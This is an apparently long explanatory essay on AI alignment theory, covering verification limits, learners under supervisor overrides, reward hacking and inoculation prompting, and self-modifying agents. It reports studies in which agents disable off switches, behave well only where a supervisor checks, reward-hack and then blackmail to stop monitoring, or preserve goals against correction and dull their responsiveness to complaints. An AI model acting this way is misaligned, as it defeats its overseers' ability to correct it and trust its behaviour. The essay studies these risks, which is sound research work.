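In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should stop trying to verify arbitrary systems. They propose starting from a finite set of models with proven properties and a finite set of operations that preserve those properties. Any system built from these in finitely many steps also has the properties, and there are infinitely many such systems. This is the induction from an invariant described earlier, with permitted operations in place of permitted updates.

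They add the requirement that the system always halts. An ordinary neural network meets it because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each input. If the input is L bits long, one can in principle run the network on all 2^L inputs and check each output with a judge, a program that approves or rejects outputs. For a text of 125 characters at eight bits each, that is about 10^301 inputs, too many to check in practice. A method that takes less computation is to run the judge while the system is in use and replace each rejected output with a harmless one that the judge approves.

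The guarantee can disappear when a developer puts the network in a loop, as in an agent that keeps calling a language model until it marks its task as finished. The loop may never end, and then there may be no final output to judge. Melo and colleagues would add a step counter, or a built-in parameter, that forces the system into a final state. For the recommender, this could mean a limit of 52 retrainings. The hidden trigger would then no longer be a mathematical obstacle, because the publisher could run the first 52 steps of C before release. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned, and that someone still has to write the judge.

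Gumbau Mezquita replies that one can check any particular finite system, but a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn into. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists") that hold in every finite structure. He adds that checking even one finite system can be infeasible in practice. Chess, for example, has about 10^44 positions by his figure, too many for any computer to go through.

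His second point is a sound argument against exhaustive checking. The first has the same weakness as the appeal to Rice's theorem. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general method for arbitrary statements, but many particular statements about all finite structures have short proofs. A publisher that limits the recommender's memory also faces only finitely many configurations. A judge that inspects every output works without a survey of configurations, as long as it stays in place. Melo and colleagues' proposal is most vulnerable here, because a system that can rewrite its own code might remove the judge or reset the counter. Their guarantee covers successors only if the permitted operations leave both intact.

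Rice's theorem therefore means that a publisher can't both let the recommender write any successor it likes and have an automatic check that accepts every safe successor and rejects every unsafe one. Löb's theorem means that the recommender can't take over the publisher's role by vouching in general for the proof system it uses. The publisher can still limit which changes are possible and accept only those with a proof. The recommender could then improve only through useful updates whose proofs are short enough to find, and the theorems don't show how many of those there are.

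## Does the diagram or the learning algorithm decide what the system pursues?

A causal influence diagram describes the problem an agent faces, and the graphical tests for incentives assume that the agent solves that problem as well as possible. But the agent is produced by a training algorithm, which may solve a different problem. Defenders of static diagrams think an analyst can handle this by diagramming the right problem. People who want to include the learning process in the model reply that nobody can tell which problem is right without first studying the algorithm.

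### Agents whose actions someone can override

Suppose an editor watches the news recommender and sometimes replaces the post it picked. The recommender might learn to ignore the editor, to pick posts the editor lets through, or to steer towards situations where the editor interferes less. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which of these responses to expect from several common learning algorithms.

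They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The standard model assumes that whatever action the policy picks is the action that happens. Langlois and Everitt drop this assumption and add a function

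P_A(a | π, s),

which is the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who inspects the agent's program before letting it act. It can also represent a damaged motor.

An agent can avoid such modifications in two ways. It has an "adversarial state incentive" if it gains by moving to states where modifications constrain it less, for example by disabling an off switch. It has an "adversarial policy incentive" if it gains by choosing a policy that doesn't trigger modifications, for example one that looks harmless to an inspector. A diagram of the true environment allows both incentives.

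In an ordinary Markov decision process, the common learning objectives all lead to optimal policies, but they lead to different policies once someone modifies the actions. Evolution strategies try many policies and favour those that collect the most reward. The supervisor's interventions affect that total, so these methods select for the best policy in the environment that includes the supervisor, and both incentives apply.

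Q-learning instead estimates a value for each action in each state. Its estimates settle when they satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. P_A does not appear in this equation. The solution is therefore the best policy for a world in which nobody modifies anything, and neither incentive applies. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning reaches this solution if every action happens in every state infinitely often, which a strict supervisor might prevent.

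A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the next action under the current policy, whereas Q-learning uses the best next action. With a supervisor present, "the next action" can mean two things. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would pick, and it ends up with the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happened. It accounts for future modifications but ignores any modification of its present action, so it has the state incentive without the policy incentive.

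### One task, four algorithms

Langlois and Everitt tested this on a small task. The agent first chooses whether to do a job in a simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it lands in the place it didn't choose. In either place it can complete the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. In the simulation, honest work earns a reward of 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Aborting the job carries a penalty of 3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes it abort the real job.

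The algorithms learned the following policies in every one of 100 training runs. The average rewards follow from the payoffs, leaving out discounting.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
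| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning learns that exploiting in reality gives a reward of 3 when it succeeds, so it values choosing reality at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. But the supervisor aborts the real job every time, and the agent gets 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Empirical Sarsa learns from these aborts, so it values reality at −2.6 and the simulation at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. It therefore chooses the simulation, but it never learns to behave well there, because it assigns a reward of 1 to exploiting in the simulation and never connects that exploitation to the aborts in reality.

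Evolution strategies compare whole policies, so they can find one that behaves well where the supervisor checks and exploits the flaw in the reward function where doing so yields the most reward. An honest agent that chose reality and completed every job would average a reward of 1.8. Langlois and Everitt liken the evolved policy to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent holds back in some situations so that a supervisor will trust it with higher stakes. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, even though both get less reward, because they exploit the reward function openly and the supervisor can see that it is flawed.

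Ignoring modifications is safer in some tasks but not in others. In one further task, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tended to leave the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tended to drink the whisky, while the other two algorithms avoided it.

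Earlier researchers had guessed that an algorithm's behavior depends on whether it learns about the policy it is currently following. Virtual Sarsa disproves this, because it learns about its current policy yet still behaves like Q-learning, which doesn't. Predicting what each algorithm would do required working out what its equations converge to. The proofs cover learners that store a separate value for every state and action, and they don't extend automatically to large neural networks. They do show that the environment and the reward alone don't determine what an agent learns to pursue.

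### A short-sighted learner inside an outer loop

In the simulations of news recommenders described earlier, an automatic tuner made readers' interests shift faster. Krueger and colleagues call the general phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm causes. They distinguish three things people often call an incentive. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and experience. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. A graphical test can at most show that an incentive may be present.

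One way to hide an incentive to change future inputs is to make the learner short-sighted, so that it counts only its present reward (γ = 0). Krueger and colleagues built a minimal test of whether this works. In each round the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did in the round before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
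| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −1/2. A short-sighted agent should still defect, and the test's designers want it to, because cooperating represents giving up reward now to change one's own future inputs. Short-sighted agents trained with a simple reinforcement learning method almost always defected.

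The experimenters then added an outer loop of population-based training, the same tuner as in the recommender simulations. Every T rounds, it ranked the agents by their reward in the last round and replaced the worst with altered copies of the best. The reward table and the short-sighted inner learning rule did not change, but in large populations the agents now often cooperated. A second test, in which the learner predicted numbers, gave similar results.

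When the interval T was several rounds, cooperation appeared because the last round's reward depends on the previous move and the outer loop selects agents that made a good one. Cooperation also appeared when T was 1. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it typically gets 0, while a habitual defector gets −1/2. Selecting on even a single round's reward therefore favours cooperators.

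The experimenters tested the two explanations separately. To test the first, they used a different outer loop, which adjusted the agents to maximise their summed reward over the interval. It produced cooperation only when T was above 1. To test the second, they ran short-sighted Q-learning with no outer loop, and in three of five runs the agents kept cooperating in 80 to 90 per cent of rounds. Such an agent usually repeats its last move, so most of what it learns about cooperating comes from rounds with a reward of 0, and most of what it learns about defecting comes from rounds with a reward of −1/2. Defecting therefore need not look better.

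Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. The agents rotate through separate copies of the environment, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever agent arrives next. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exceptions were runs with small populations and short intervals, where up to 20 per cent of moves were still cooperative. Context swapping did not work well in the simulated news recommender. Its main assumption is that the copies don't influence one another, which a real publisher would also struggle to ensure because readers in different groups talk to each other.

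Most tuning methods have less control over the outcome than population-based training, so they may reveal less. The tests show that a developer can keep the reward and the learning rule the same, add a routine tool to improve performance, and get an agent that pursues something else.

### The same reward under different instructions

These results are from 2020 and 2021 and concern very small learners. More recent experiments address a related question about language models by varying how the training instructions describe the rewarded behaviour.

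In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend, such as passing a coding test without solving the problem. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models learned about certain hacks from their instructions or from synthetic documents, then trained by reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks, which were vulnerable to those hacks. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in tests unrelated to the coding tasks, for example by sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. With inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions describe hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned.

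Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect test cases and described two possible hacks in the instructions. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so nearly 100 per cent of the time. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether a model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for a legal violation. Over five training runs, ordinary reward hackers scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models given the same tasks and reward, but also told that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, had scores very similar to those of models that never learned to hack.

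Jose and Stastny also tried to supply this framing before reinforcement learning began, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking, even under hostile questioning. Yet after the same reinforcement learning it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every ordinary reward hacker. The documents had already raised its score on the blackmail test before reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when the experimenters excluded that test. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between hacking and misalignment. Documents that created a new link between hacking and a particular style of ethical reasoning did change the model in the intended direction. The study covers one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or better-designed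 collection of documents might have worked.

Supervised training, where a model learns to imitate given answers, allows a cleaner comparison because the answers can stay identical. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on coding answers that all cheated by hard-coding the visible test case. The model learned to cheat when the training instructions were ordinary. It cheated less if the training instructions had asked for cheating and that request was later removed, and under two of the four wordings it also solved more problems correctly than before training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the effect doesn't come merely from using different instructions in training and testing. The method can be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one instruction far less effective.

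Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. If the training instructions said that the model always speaks Spanish, it later answered in English but often still in capitals. To explain this, they propose that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general. In support of this, an instruction that relied on an invented association worked only after earlier training had taught the model that association.

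It is less certain how far the effect extends. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models and found consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment. In the main runs with hints in the instructions, the most misaligned models had overall misalignment rates of about 4 to 6 per cent, and one model reached 8.6 per cent in a further comparison of different hints. They also compared six sets of instructions on one model, and the highest misalignment on two tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. That comparison included a penalty for moving away from the original model, which may have blurred the result, because their later runs suggest that such a penalty reduces misalignment.

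Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that after supervised training with inoculation, a model can pass standard tests for misalignment but still act misaligned when a prompt contains a trigger. Instructions similar in form to the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. This happened less when models trained on their own answers or on written-out reasoning, which are both closer to the reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses. So the framing of training can change what a model learns from the same reward, but researchers can't yet predict by how much, and they can't always predict the direction.

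### Could anyone have drawn the right diagram?

Defenders of static diagrams reply that the outer loop belongs in the diagram. They argue that if an analyst leaves out a procedure that selects among agents, the incentive tests will give wrong answers because the diagram is incomplete. Langlois and Everitt use diagrams this way, to show the environment a learning algorithm optimises for, which may differ from the true one. Their diagram for evolution strategies includes the supervisor's effect on actions, while their diagram for Q-learning omits it, and the incentive tests give the right answers for both.

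Langlois and Everitt knew which diagram to draw because they had proved what each algorithm converges to. The diagram summarises that proof but can't replace it. They could draw only a partial diagram for Empirical Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa's two conditions on a policy don't amount to maximising any single quantity, so no diagram with one decision captures them, and in some environments no policy satisfies both.

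The case for drawing the loop beforehand is much stronger for population-based training. Its developers choose the interval, the round that counts and the number of agents to replace. An analyst could treat an agent's whole policy as the decision and its reward in the last round as the utility. A path then runs from the policy through the previous move to the reward, even when T is 1. An analyst who treated only the current move as the decision would miss the case where T is 1. Krueger and colleagues expected shorter intervals and larger populations to produce more cooperation, and their experiments confirmed it.

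The same path exists for the plain short-sighted agents, which almost always defected, and for the Q-learning agents, which cooperated in some runs and not in others. A developer could have used the diagram to spot the risk in all of them, but not to predict which would cooperate.

An outer loop can also be informal. Suppose the publisher rewards each version of the recommender for one week's clicks, but the staff keep whichever version has had the most clicks over three weeks. In the earlier example, where the reader takes a week to become agitated, polarising posts average a 50 per cent click rate over three weeks and varied posts 40 per cent. The weekly reward favours varied posts, while the staff's choice favours any version that happens to show polarising ones. A diagram could include this loop if the person drawing it thought of the staff as part of the training process, but it wouldn't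 show how strongly each pressure acts, which determines which one wins.

The reply helps least with the language models, because everyone already knew that their outer loop was reinforcement learning with a reward for passing tests. The models trained with and without inoculation prompts had the same reward, and both learned to collect it. Blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system had no effect on that reward, so a graphical test would correctly find no incentive for it. Many policies earn the same reward in training but behave differently elsewhere, and which one a model learns depends on the learning process, which a diagram of the training task leaves out.

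An analyst could add a mechanism node for how a model's earlier training shapes what it learns from a reward, but would then need to know what that node does. Jose and Stastny saw a straightforward reason to expect their documents to protect the model, because the same framing works in a prompt and similar documents had changed models' apparent beliefs before. They knew the reward, the tasks and the training algorithm, but the model still became more misaligned than it did without the documents.

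## Does a safety guarantee survive self-modification?

A publisher who releases a new recommender every Monday needs a safety guarantee that covers later versions as well as the one tested. The earlier argument by induction provides one if the first version is safe and every permitted change is certain to preserve safety. But the publisher can usually be only fairly confident that the next revision will preserve safety, and small doubts about each revision can add up to a large doubt about whether they all will.

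### How the risk grows with each revision

If each revision preserves a property with probability p, independently of the others, and nothing restores the property once it is lost, then the property survives n revisions with probability pⁿ. The last assumption may not hold if overseers correct errors.

| Chance per revision | 10 revisions | 52 revisions | 100 revisions | 500 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
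| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.9995 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

For a 95 per cent chance of no failure over 100 weekly revisions, or about two years, p has to be about 0.9995. That allows one failure in roughly 2,000 revisions. The publisher cannot establish such a low rate by observation alone, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 6,000 revisions in a row without a failure, which would take 115 years.

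If each revision independently preserves safety with a fixed probability p below 1, the chance that safety survives n revisions is pⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. For a permanent guarantee, the risk per revision has to fall fast enough. If the first revision has a 2.5 per cent chance of failing and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 5 per cent. This limit holds even if the failures are not independent, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

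The risks of successive revisions are often not independent, because versions of a system tend to share a training procedure and a safety test. Suppose the only danger is a flaw in the test that would let every revision go wrong, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the flaw exists. Each revision then has a 0.99 chance of preserving safety, and so do all 100 together. Suppose instead that exactly one of the 100 revisions will introduce a bug that makes the system unsafe, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each revision again has a 0.99 chance of preserving safety, but safety is certain to be lost within 100 revisions. A 0.99 chance per revision is therefore compatible with any chance from 0 to 0.99 that safety survives all 100.

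The publisher needs to know the probability that a revision preserves safety given that all earlier ones did. The publisher can multiply these probabilities without assuming that revisions are independent, but the probabilities may change over time. Suppose the publisher keeps whichever version gets the most clicks among those that pass the safety test, and unsafe versions get more clicks. The publisher will then tend to keep unsafe versions that the test misses, so a success rate measured on the first ten revisions may overestimate the rate for the next ninety.

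### An agent that keeps its goal

One way to avoid this arithmetic is to prove that the step never fails. Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove this for an agent that can change itself in any way at any time. Their result depends on how the agent values the future, and they compare three ways of valuing it.

| Agent | Judges later events by | Expects later actions to come from | Attitude to changing itself |
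|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or its future policy | Seeks an easier goal |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | Avoids changes that hurt its present goal |

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility depends on winning, but a bug also lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor γ the most any agent can expect is 1/(1−γ). A hedonistic agent types the command because, by its own measure, doing so achieves this maximum. It then has no reason to play well, and in the worst case its only incentive is to survive so that it keeps receiving the new utility.

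A realistic agent predicts how many games it would win after typing the command. It would win fewer, because the changed agent would value every move equally, so the realistic agent does not change its utility function.

Everitt and colleagues prove this in general. Let π₁ be the agent's first policy and π_t the one it has at time t, and let Q(h, a) be the total utility the agent can expect after history h and action a, judged by its original utility function. If π₁ is optimal by the realistic valuation, then

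Q(h, π_t(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

for every history h that the agent's own choices can produce. Each successor therefore does as well by the original goal as the first version would have done in its place.

The proof is by induction over versions of the policy. If the current policy chooses optimally, it will not pick a successor that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so such a successor has a lower expected utility than π₁. The next policy must therefore choose optimally too, and the same argument applies to each policy after it.

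The earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The 2016 theorem drops that requirement. A realistic agent may break ties in any way, for instance by replacing its program with a faster one that makes equally good choices.

Several assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real systems. The agent must know what each change would do to it. It must also be able to work out the expected utility of its successors, which the Löbian obstacle makes difficult for agents that rely on proofs. As in the reward-tampering designs described earlier, the agent's utility and its predictions about the world must not depend on the changes it makes to itself. The theorem also covers only histories that the agent's own actions lead to, so a successor may behave badly in situations that would arise only after some other action. The recommender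 can end up in such a situation if an editor sometimes replaces its post.

The theorem also guarantees only that the goal stays the same. If the original utility function counts clicks and agitated readers click more, every successor will keep agitating readers. Like the agent with foresight described earlier, a realistic agent resists its designers' corrections. Everitt and colleagues add that if the designers planned to update the utility function as the agent learned what people want, the agent would have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. It might also stop trying unfamiliar actions, since exploration usually lowers expected utility.

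### When the agent is only nearly optimal

No real recommender chooses perfectly, so it matters whether the theorem still roughly holds for an agent that almost does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that it may not. They keep the 2016 model but let the agent's choices fall short of the best possible expected utility by up to ε, measured from the start. They prove that at time t, the expected loss from then on is at most

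min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)),

and that some agents come close to losing this much. The first term grows exponentially until it reaches the second, at which point the agent may lose everything it could have gained.

Discounting explains why. With γ = 0.9, the agent can expect a utility of at most 10, and ε = 0.1 is 1 per cent of that. A successor could act perfectly for 44 steps and as badly as possible from then on. At the start, everything after step 44 is worth only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097. Choosing this successor therefore lowers expected utility by less than ε, so the agent may choose it. At step 45, the agent's expected utility is 0, when it could have been 10.

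The bound on the loss in this example is 0.1 at step 1, 0.29 at step 11, 0.82 at step 21 and 6.8 at step 41. Making the agent more accurate doesn't help much. If ε is a hundred times smaller, the bound reaches 10 at step 89 instead of step 45. The bound grows faster with heavier discounting.

An agent that cannot modify itself avoids this problem if it replans at every step and stays within ε of the best each time. A self-modifying agent may have replaced its planning procedure. Being within ε of the best is therefore true at the start but is not an invariant, because a permitted change can make it false.

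An outside check could restore it by measuring every version from the present moment onward. The successor in the example would already fail at step 2, when its future failure costs about 0.108. The agent can't be trusted to make this check itself, since its own judgement is what's slightly wrong. (The guarantee is also an average. However small ε is, the agent can choose a successor that fails completely after some sufficiently rare observation.)

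Other imperfections cause losses that stay bounded over time. Suppose an agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step. Tětek and colleagues show that it loses at most 2ε/(1−γ), whether or not it can modify itself. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10 at any time. The agent protects its slightly wrong goal, just as the realistic agent protects the right one. Slightly wrong beliefs and too much impatience also cause bounded losses.

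That is less comforting than it sounds, because "slightly wrong" here means wrong by at most ε in every possible situation. Clicks don't approximate what readers want that closely in every situation. They may match it well when readers are calm but differ greatly from it once posts have made readers agitated.

The exponential loss is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every nearly optimal agent will suffer it. Their model also leaves out people who could correct the agent. Someone who cares only about discounted utility loses at most ε, because the damage comes late. The result matters for designers who care about the long run and discount it only because long-run planning is too hard to compute.

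### What a changing learner can still learn

Agents that learn from data face a further problem, because changing their own learning system can reduce what they can learn from later data. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) divides a learner into five parts that it might change.

| Part | What can change | Possible change to the recommender |
|---|---|---|
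| Algorithmic | The update rule and when training stops | Larger corrections after each batch of clicks |
| Representational | The set of predictors to choose from | Curved dividing lines as well as straight ones |
| Architectural | How the components connect | A new memory store |
| Substrate | The kind of machine it runs on | A machine with a small, fixed memory |
| Metacognitive | The rule for accepting changes | A larger gain required before each change |

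The learner makes a change only when it can prove that the change will immediately raise its utility. The reachable family is the set of all predictors that the learner could use after any series of changes this rule allows, starting from its first version. It includes predictors that the learner may never choose.

The main theorem concerns the capacity of this family, measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that its predictors can label in every possible way. For example, if each predictor labels posts as partisan when their numerical score is above some cutoff, the VC dimension is 1. A cutoff can be chosen to label a single post either way, but with two posts, no cutoff can label only the lower-scoring one partisan.

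Wang and colleagues prove that the reachable family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" has a specific meaning here. For any margin of error ε and any small probability of failure δ, there is a number of examples that is enough to find a predictor within ε of the best in the family, whatever distribution the examples come from. With VC dimension K, that number grows roughly as

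(K + log(1/δ)) / ε².

If K is finite, a large enough sample gives a good estimate of the error of every predictor in the family at once. If K is infinite, then for any sample size, the family can label some larger set of posts in every possible way. The labels the learner has seen then don't determine the remaining labels, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

A learner can cross this boundary in small steps. Suppose the recommender labels each post by whether a polynomial in its score is positive, and each revision may raise the polynomial's degree by one. Polynomials of degree up to d have a VC dimension of d + 1, so every version is learnable on its own. But the reachable family contains polynomials of every degree, so its VC dimension is infinite. Nobody could discover this by examining one version, because it results from the rule for accepting changes, which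 sets no limit on the degree.

The cap has to apply to the whole reachable family, not just to each version separately. If each version contains just one predictor, each has a VC dimension of 0, yet the versions together might contain every possible way of labelling posts. The paper originally stated the condition for each version separately, and its current text corrects this.

Whether an agent would cross the boundary depends on its utility function. The proof that some agents will cross it assumes that the agent can always raise its capacity without fitting its data worse, and that its utility includes a bonus for capacity. Each such increase in capacity then raises its utility, so the agent never stops making them. Without the bonus, an agent may still cross the boundary if nothing prevents it, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

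The boundary is also less sharp on a real computer. A program stored in b bits can represent at most 2^b different predictors, so its VC dimension is at most b. A learner with limited memory therefore always has finite capacity, and the practical question is whether that capacity is small enough for the available data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well with far more capacity than worst-case theory supports. A learner that exceeds the cap loses a guarantee but may still perform well.

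A learner can also lose the guarantee if it has too little memory. In the paper's example, the learner has to find a cutoff among the whole numbers. If it moves to a machine with a fixed number of internal states, some samples that call for different cutoffs will leave it in the same state, so it can't tell them apart. It then loses the guarantee even though the family of predictors, as specified, still has a VC dimension of 1.

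### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a rule for keeping a self-modifying learner within the boundary. Before any changes, someone fixes a family of predictors with a VC dimension of at most K and sets aside validation data that the learner does not train on. A change must then pass two gates. The new version's predictors must all belong to the fixed family, and its error on the validation data must be at least 2e + τ lower than the current version's. Here e is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error for any predictor in the family, and τ is an extra margin.

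Suppose e is 2 percentage points, τ is 1 point, and the current version has a validation error of 30 per cent. A new version needs a validation error of 25 per cent or less. The old version's true error is at least 28 per cent and the new version's is at most 27 per cent, so the true error has fallen by at least 1 point, which is τ.

The overall confidence does not decline with the number of changes, unlike the 0.99 that became 0.37, because the estimate e covers every predictor in the fixed family at once. All the accepted changes are improvements if the validation data are representative; otherwise, any of them might be a mistake. The publisher takes that risk once, when drawing the data, and can then reuse them for many changes. This no longer holds if someone adjusts the family, the cap or the margins after looking at the validation results.

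The rule also limits the number of changes. If the true error starts at 30 per cent and no predictor in the family can get below 10 per cent, a margin of 1 percentage point allows at most 20 accepted changes. To improve further, the learner needs a larger family and more data to support it.

The guarantee holds only if the rule for accepting changes cannot change, or if every permitted change to it preserves the cap. Someone also has to calculate the cap, which is hard for a system that changes its architecture, tools and memory together. Separate limits on each part may not limit the combination.

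The most serious gap for the news recommender is the assumption that training and validation examples come independently from one fixed distribution. The recommender's posts influence the clicks it will learn from, which violates this assumption. Wang and colleagues say that such data need different statistical tools.

The theorem also doesn't specify what the learner is good at. A recommender that passes both gates may have become better at predicting which posts will agitate people. The publisher could define error as the share of posts that break a safety rule, and the gates would then guarantee that this share falls with every change. But that would require reliable labels for unsafe posts, and a low share can still include rare but serious failures.

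There is little evidence that the gates help in practice. The earlier version of the paper reported small numerical experiments. In one, a learner that kept enlarging its family of predictors finished with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for a learner with a cap. The current version relies only on the proofs.

### Keeping the agent correctable

In a 2026 position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, the same three researchers use this framework to argue that a self-modifying agent has to behave acceptably now and also remain "teachable". An agent is teachable if, after any permitted series of changes, it can still take in new information from people, including corrections and new goals, and apply it beyond the cases it was shown.

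An agent can lose this ability while its ordinary behaviour stays the same. Suppose the recommender learns from both clicks and readers' complaints, and every rewrite halves the weight it gives to complaints. After ten rewrites, a complaint has about a thousandth of its original effect, too little to change what the recommender does. The recommender still processes every complaint and may pass all its usual tests. The paper suggests that an agent may have a reason to make such changes if corrections tend to lower its utility.

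As a remedy, the paper proposes adding a "learnability floor" to the two-gate rule, so that the system rejects any change that would make it too unresponsive to correction. Testers could measure responsiveness by giving each new version the same small batch of corrections and checking how much its behaviour changes on related cases. The paper also recommends reserving some of the system's capacity for future corrections, so that ordinary training cannot use it up.

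A small experiment in the paper compared two learners on the same artificial task, one that stopped training at a fixed limit and one that continued well beyond it. Their accuracy on familiar data was almost identical, at 0.917 and 0.915, but the gap between test and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. After the same batch of corrections, accuracy on related cases rose by 0.0050 for the learner that stopped and by 0.0044 for the one that continued.

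The paper describes this as a 12 per cent drop in the benefit of correction, but the difference is 0.0006, while the reported variation around each figure is more than 0.003. Neither learner modified itself; one trained for longer than the other. The experiment, which the paper presents as a toy illustration, is more useful as an example of how to measure teachability than as evidence that self-modification reduces it.

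Teachability can conflict with the goal preservation that Everitt and colleagues proved, because a teachable agent has to accept new goals. A designer who wants both has to make openness to correction part of the original goal, as in the direct-learning design described earlier. Even then, the outcome depends on who does the correcting. For example, a publisher who wants more clicks could teach a perfectly teachable recommender to agitate readers.

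## Does recursive oversight stay safe if each step is safe?

A rule that accepts only good changes to a system needs a judge to identify them, but people may be unable to judge systems whose work they cannot check. In recursive oversight, earlier versions of the system help people judge later ones. This makes the overseer part of the recursive process, because each version helps determine what the next one learns. Supporters hope that if every round is safe, the whole sequence will be too.

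### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that no unaided person can answer reliably. Suppose the publisher wants to know whether its recommender manipulates readers. A human reviewer cannot work this out from millions of logged posts, but has an AI assistant that can handle simpler questions. One round goes like this:

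1. The reviewer splits the question into simpler ones, such as which readers' opinions changed most and what those readers had seen.
2. Copies of the assistant answer the simpler questions.
3. The reviewer combines their answers into an answer to the original question. This is the amplification step, since the reviewer and the copies can do more together than either could alone.
4. Developers train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly. This is called distillation.

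The new assistant then answers the simpler questions in the next round, so the reviewer can take on harder ones.

In the ideal case, every assistant imitates perfectly. If the first assistant answers as one reviewer working alone would, and each question splits into ten subquestions, the next assistant answers as a reviewer with ten helpers would. After three rounds, the assistant answers as a tree of 1,111 people would. The limit of this process is an endless tree of humans consulting humans, known as HCH ("humans consulting HCH").

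The safety argument is an induction with two premises. Combining safe answers must produce a safe answer, and training an assistant to imitate safe answers must produce a safe assistant. Either premise can fail. For example, a reviewer may combine correct answers wrongly, or the new assistant may match the reviewer on the training questions but behave differently on others.

### One round as a diagram

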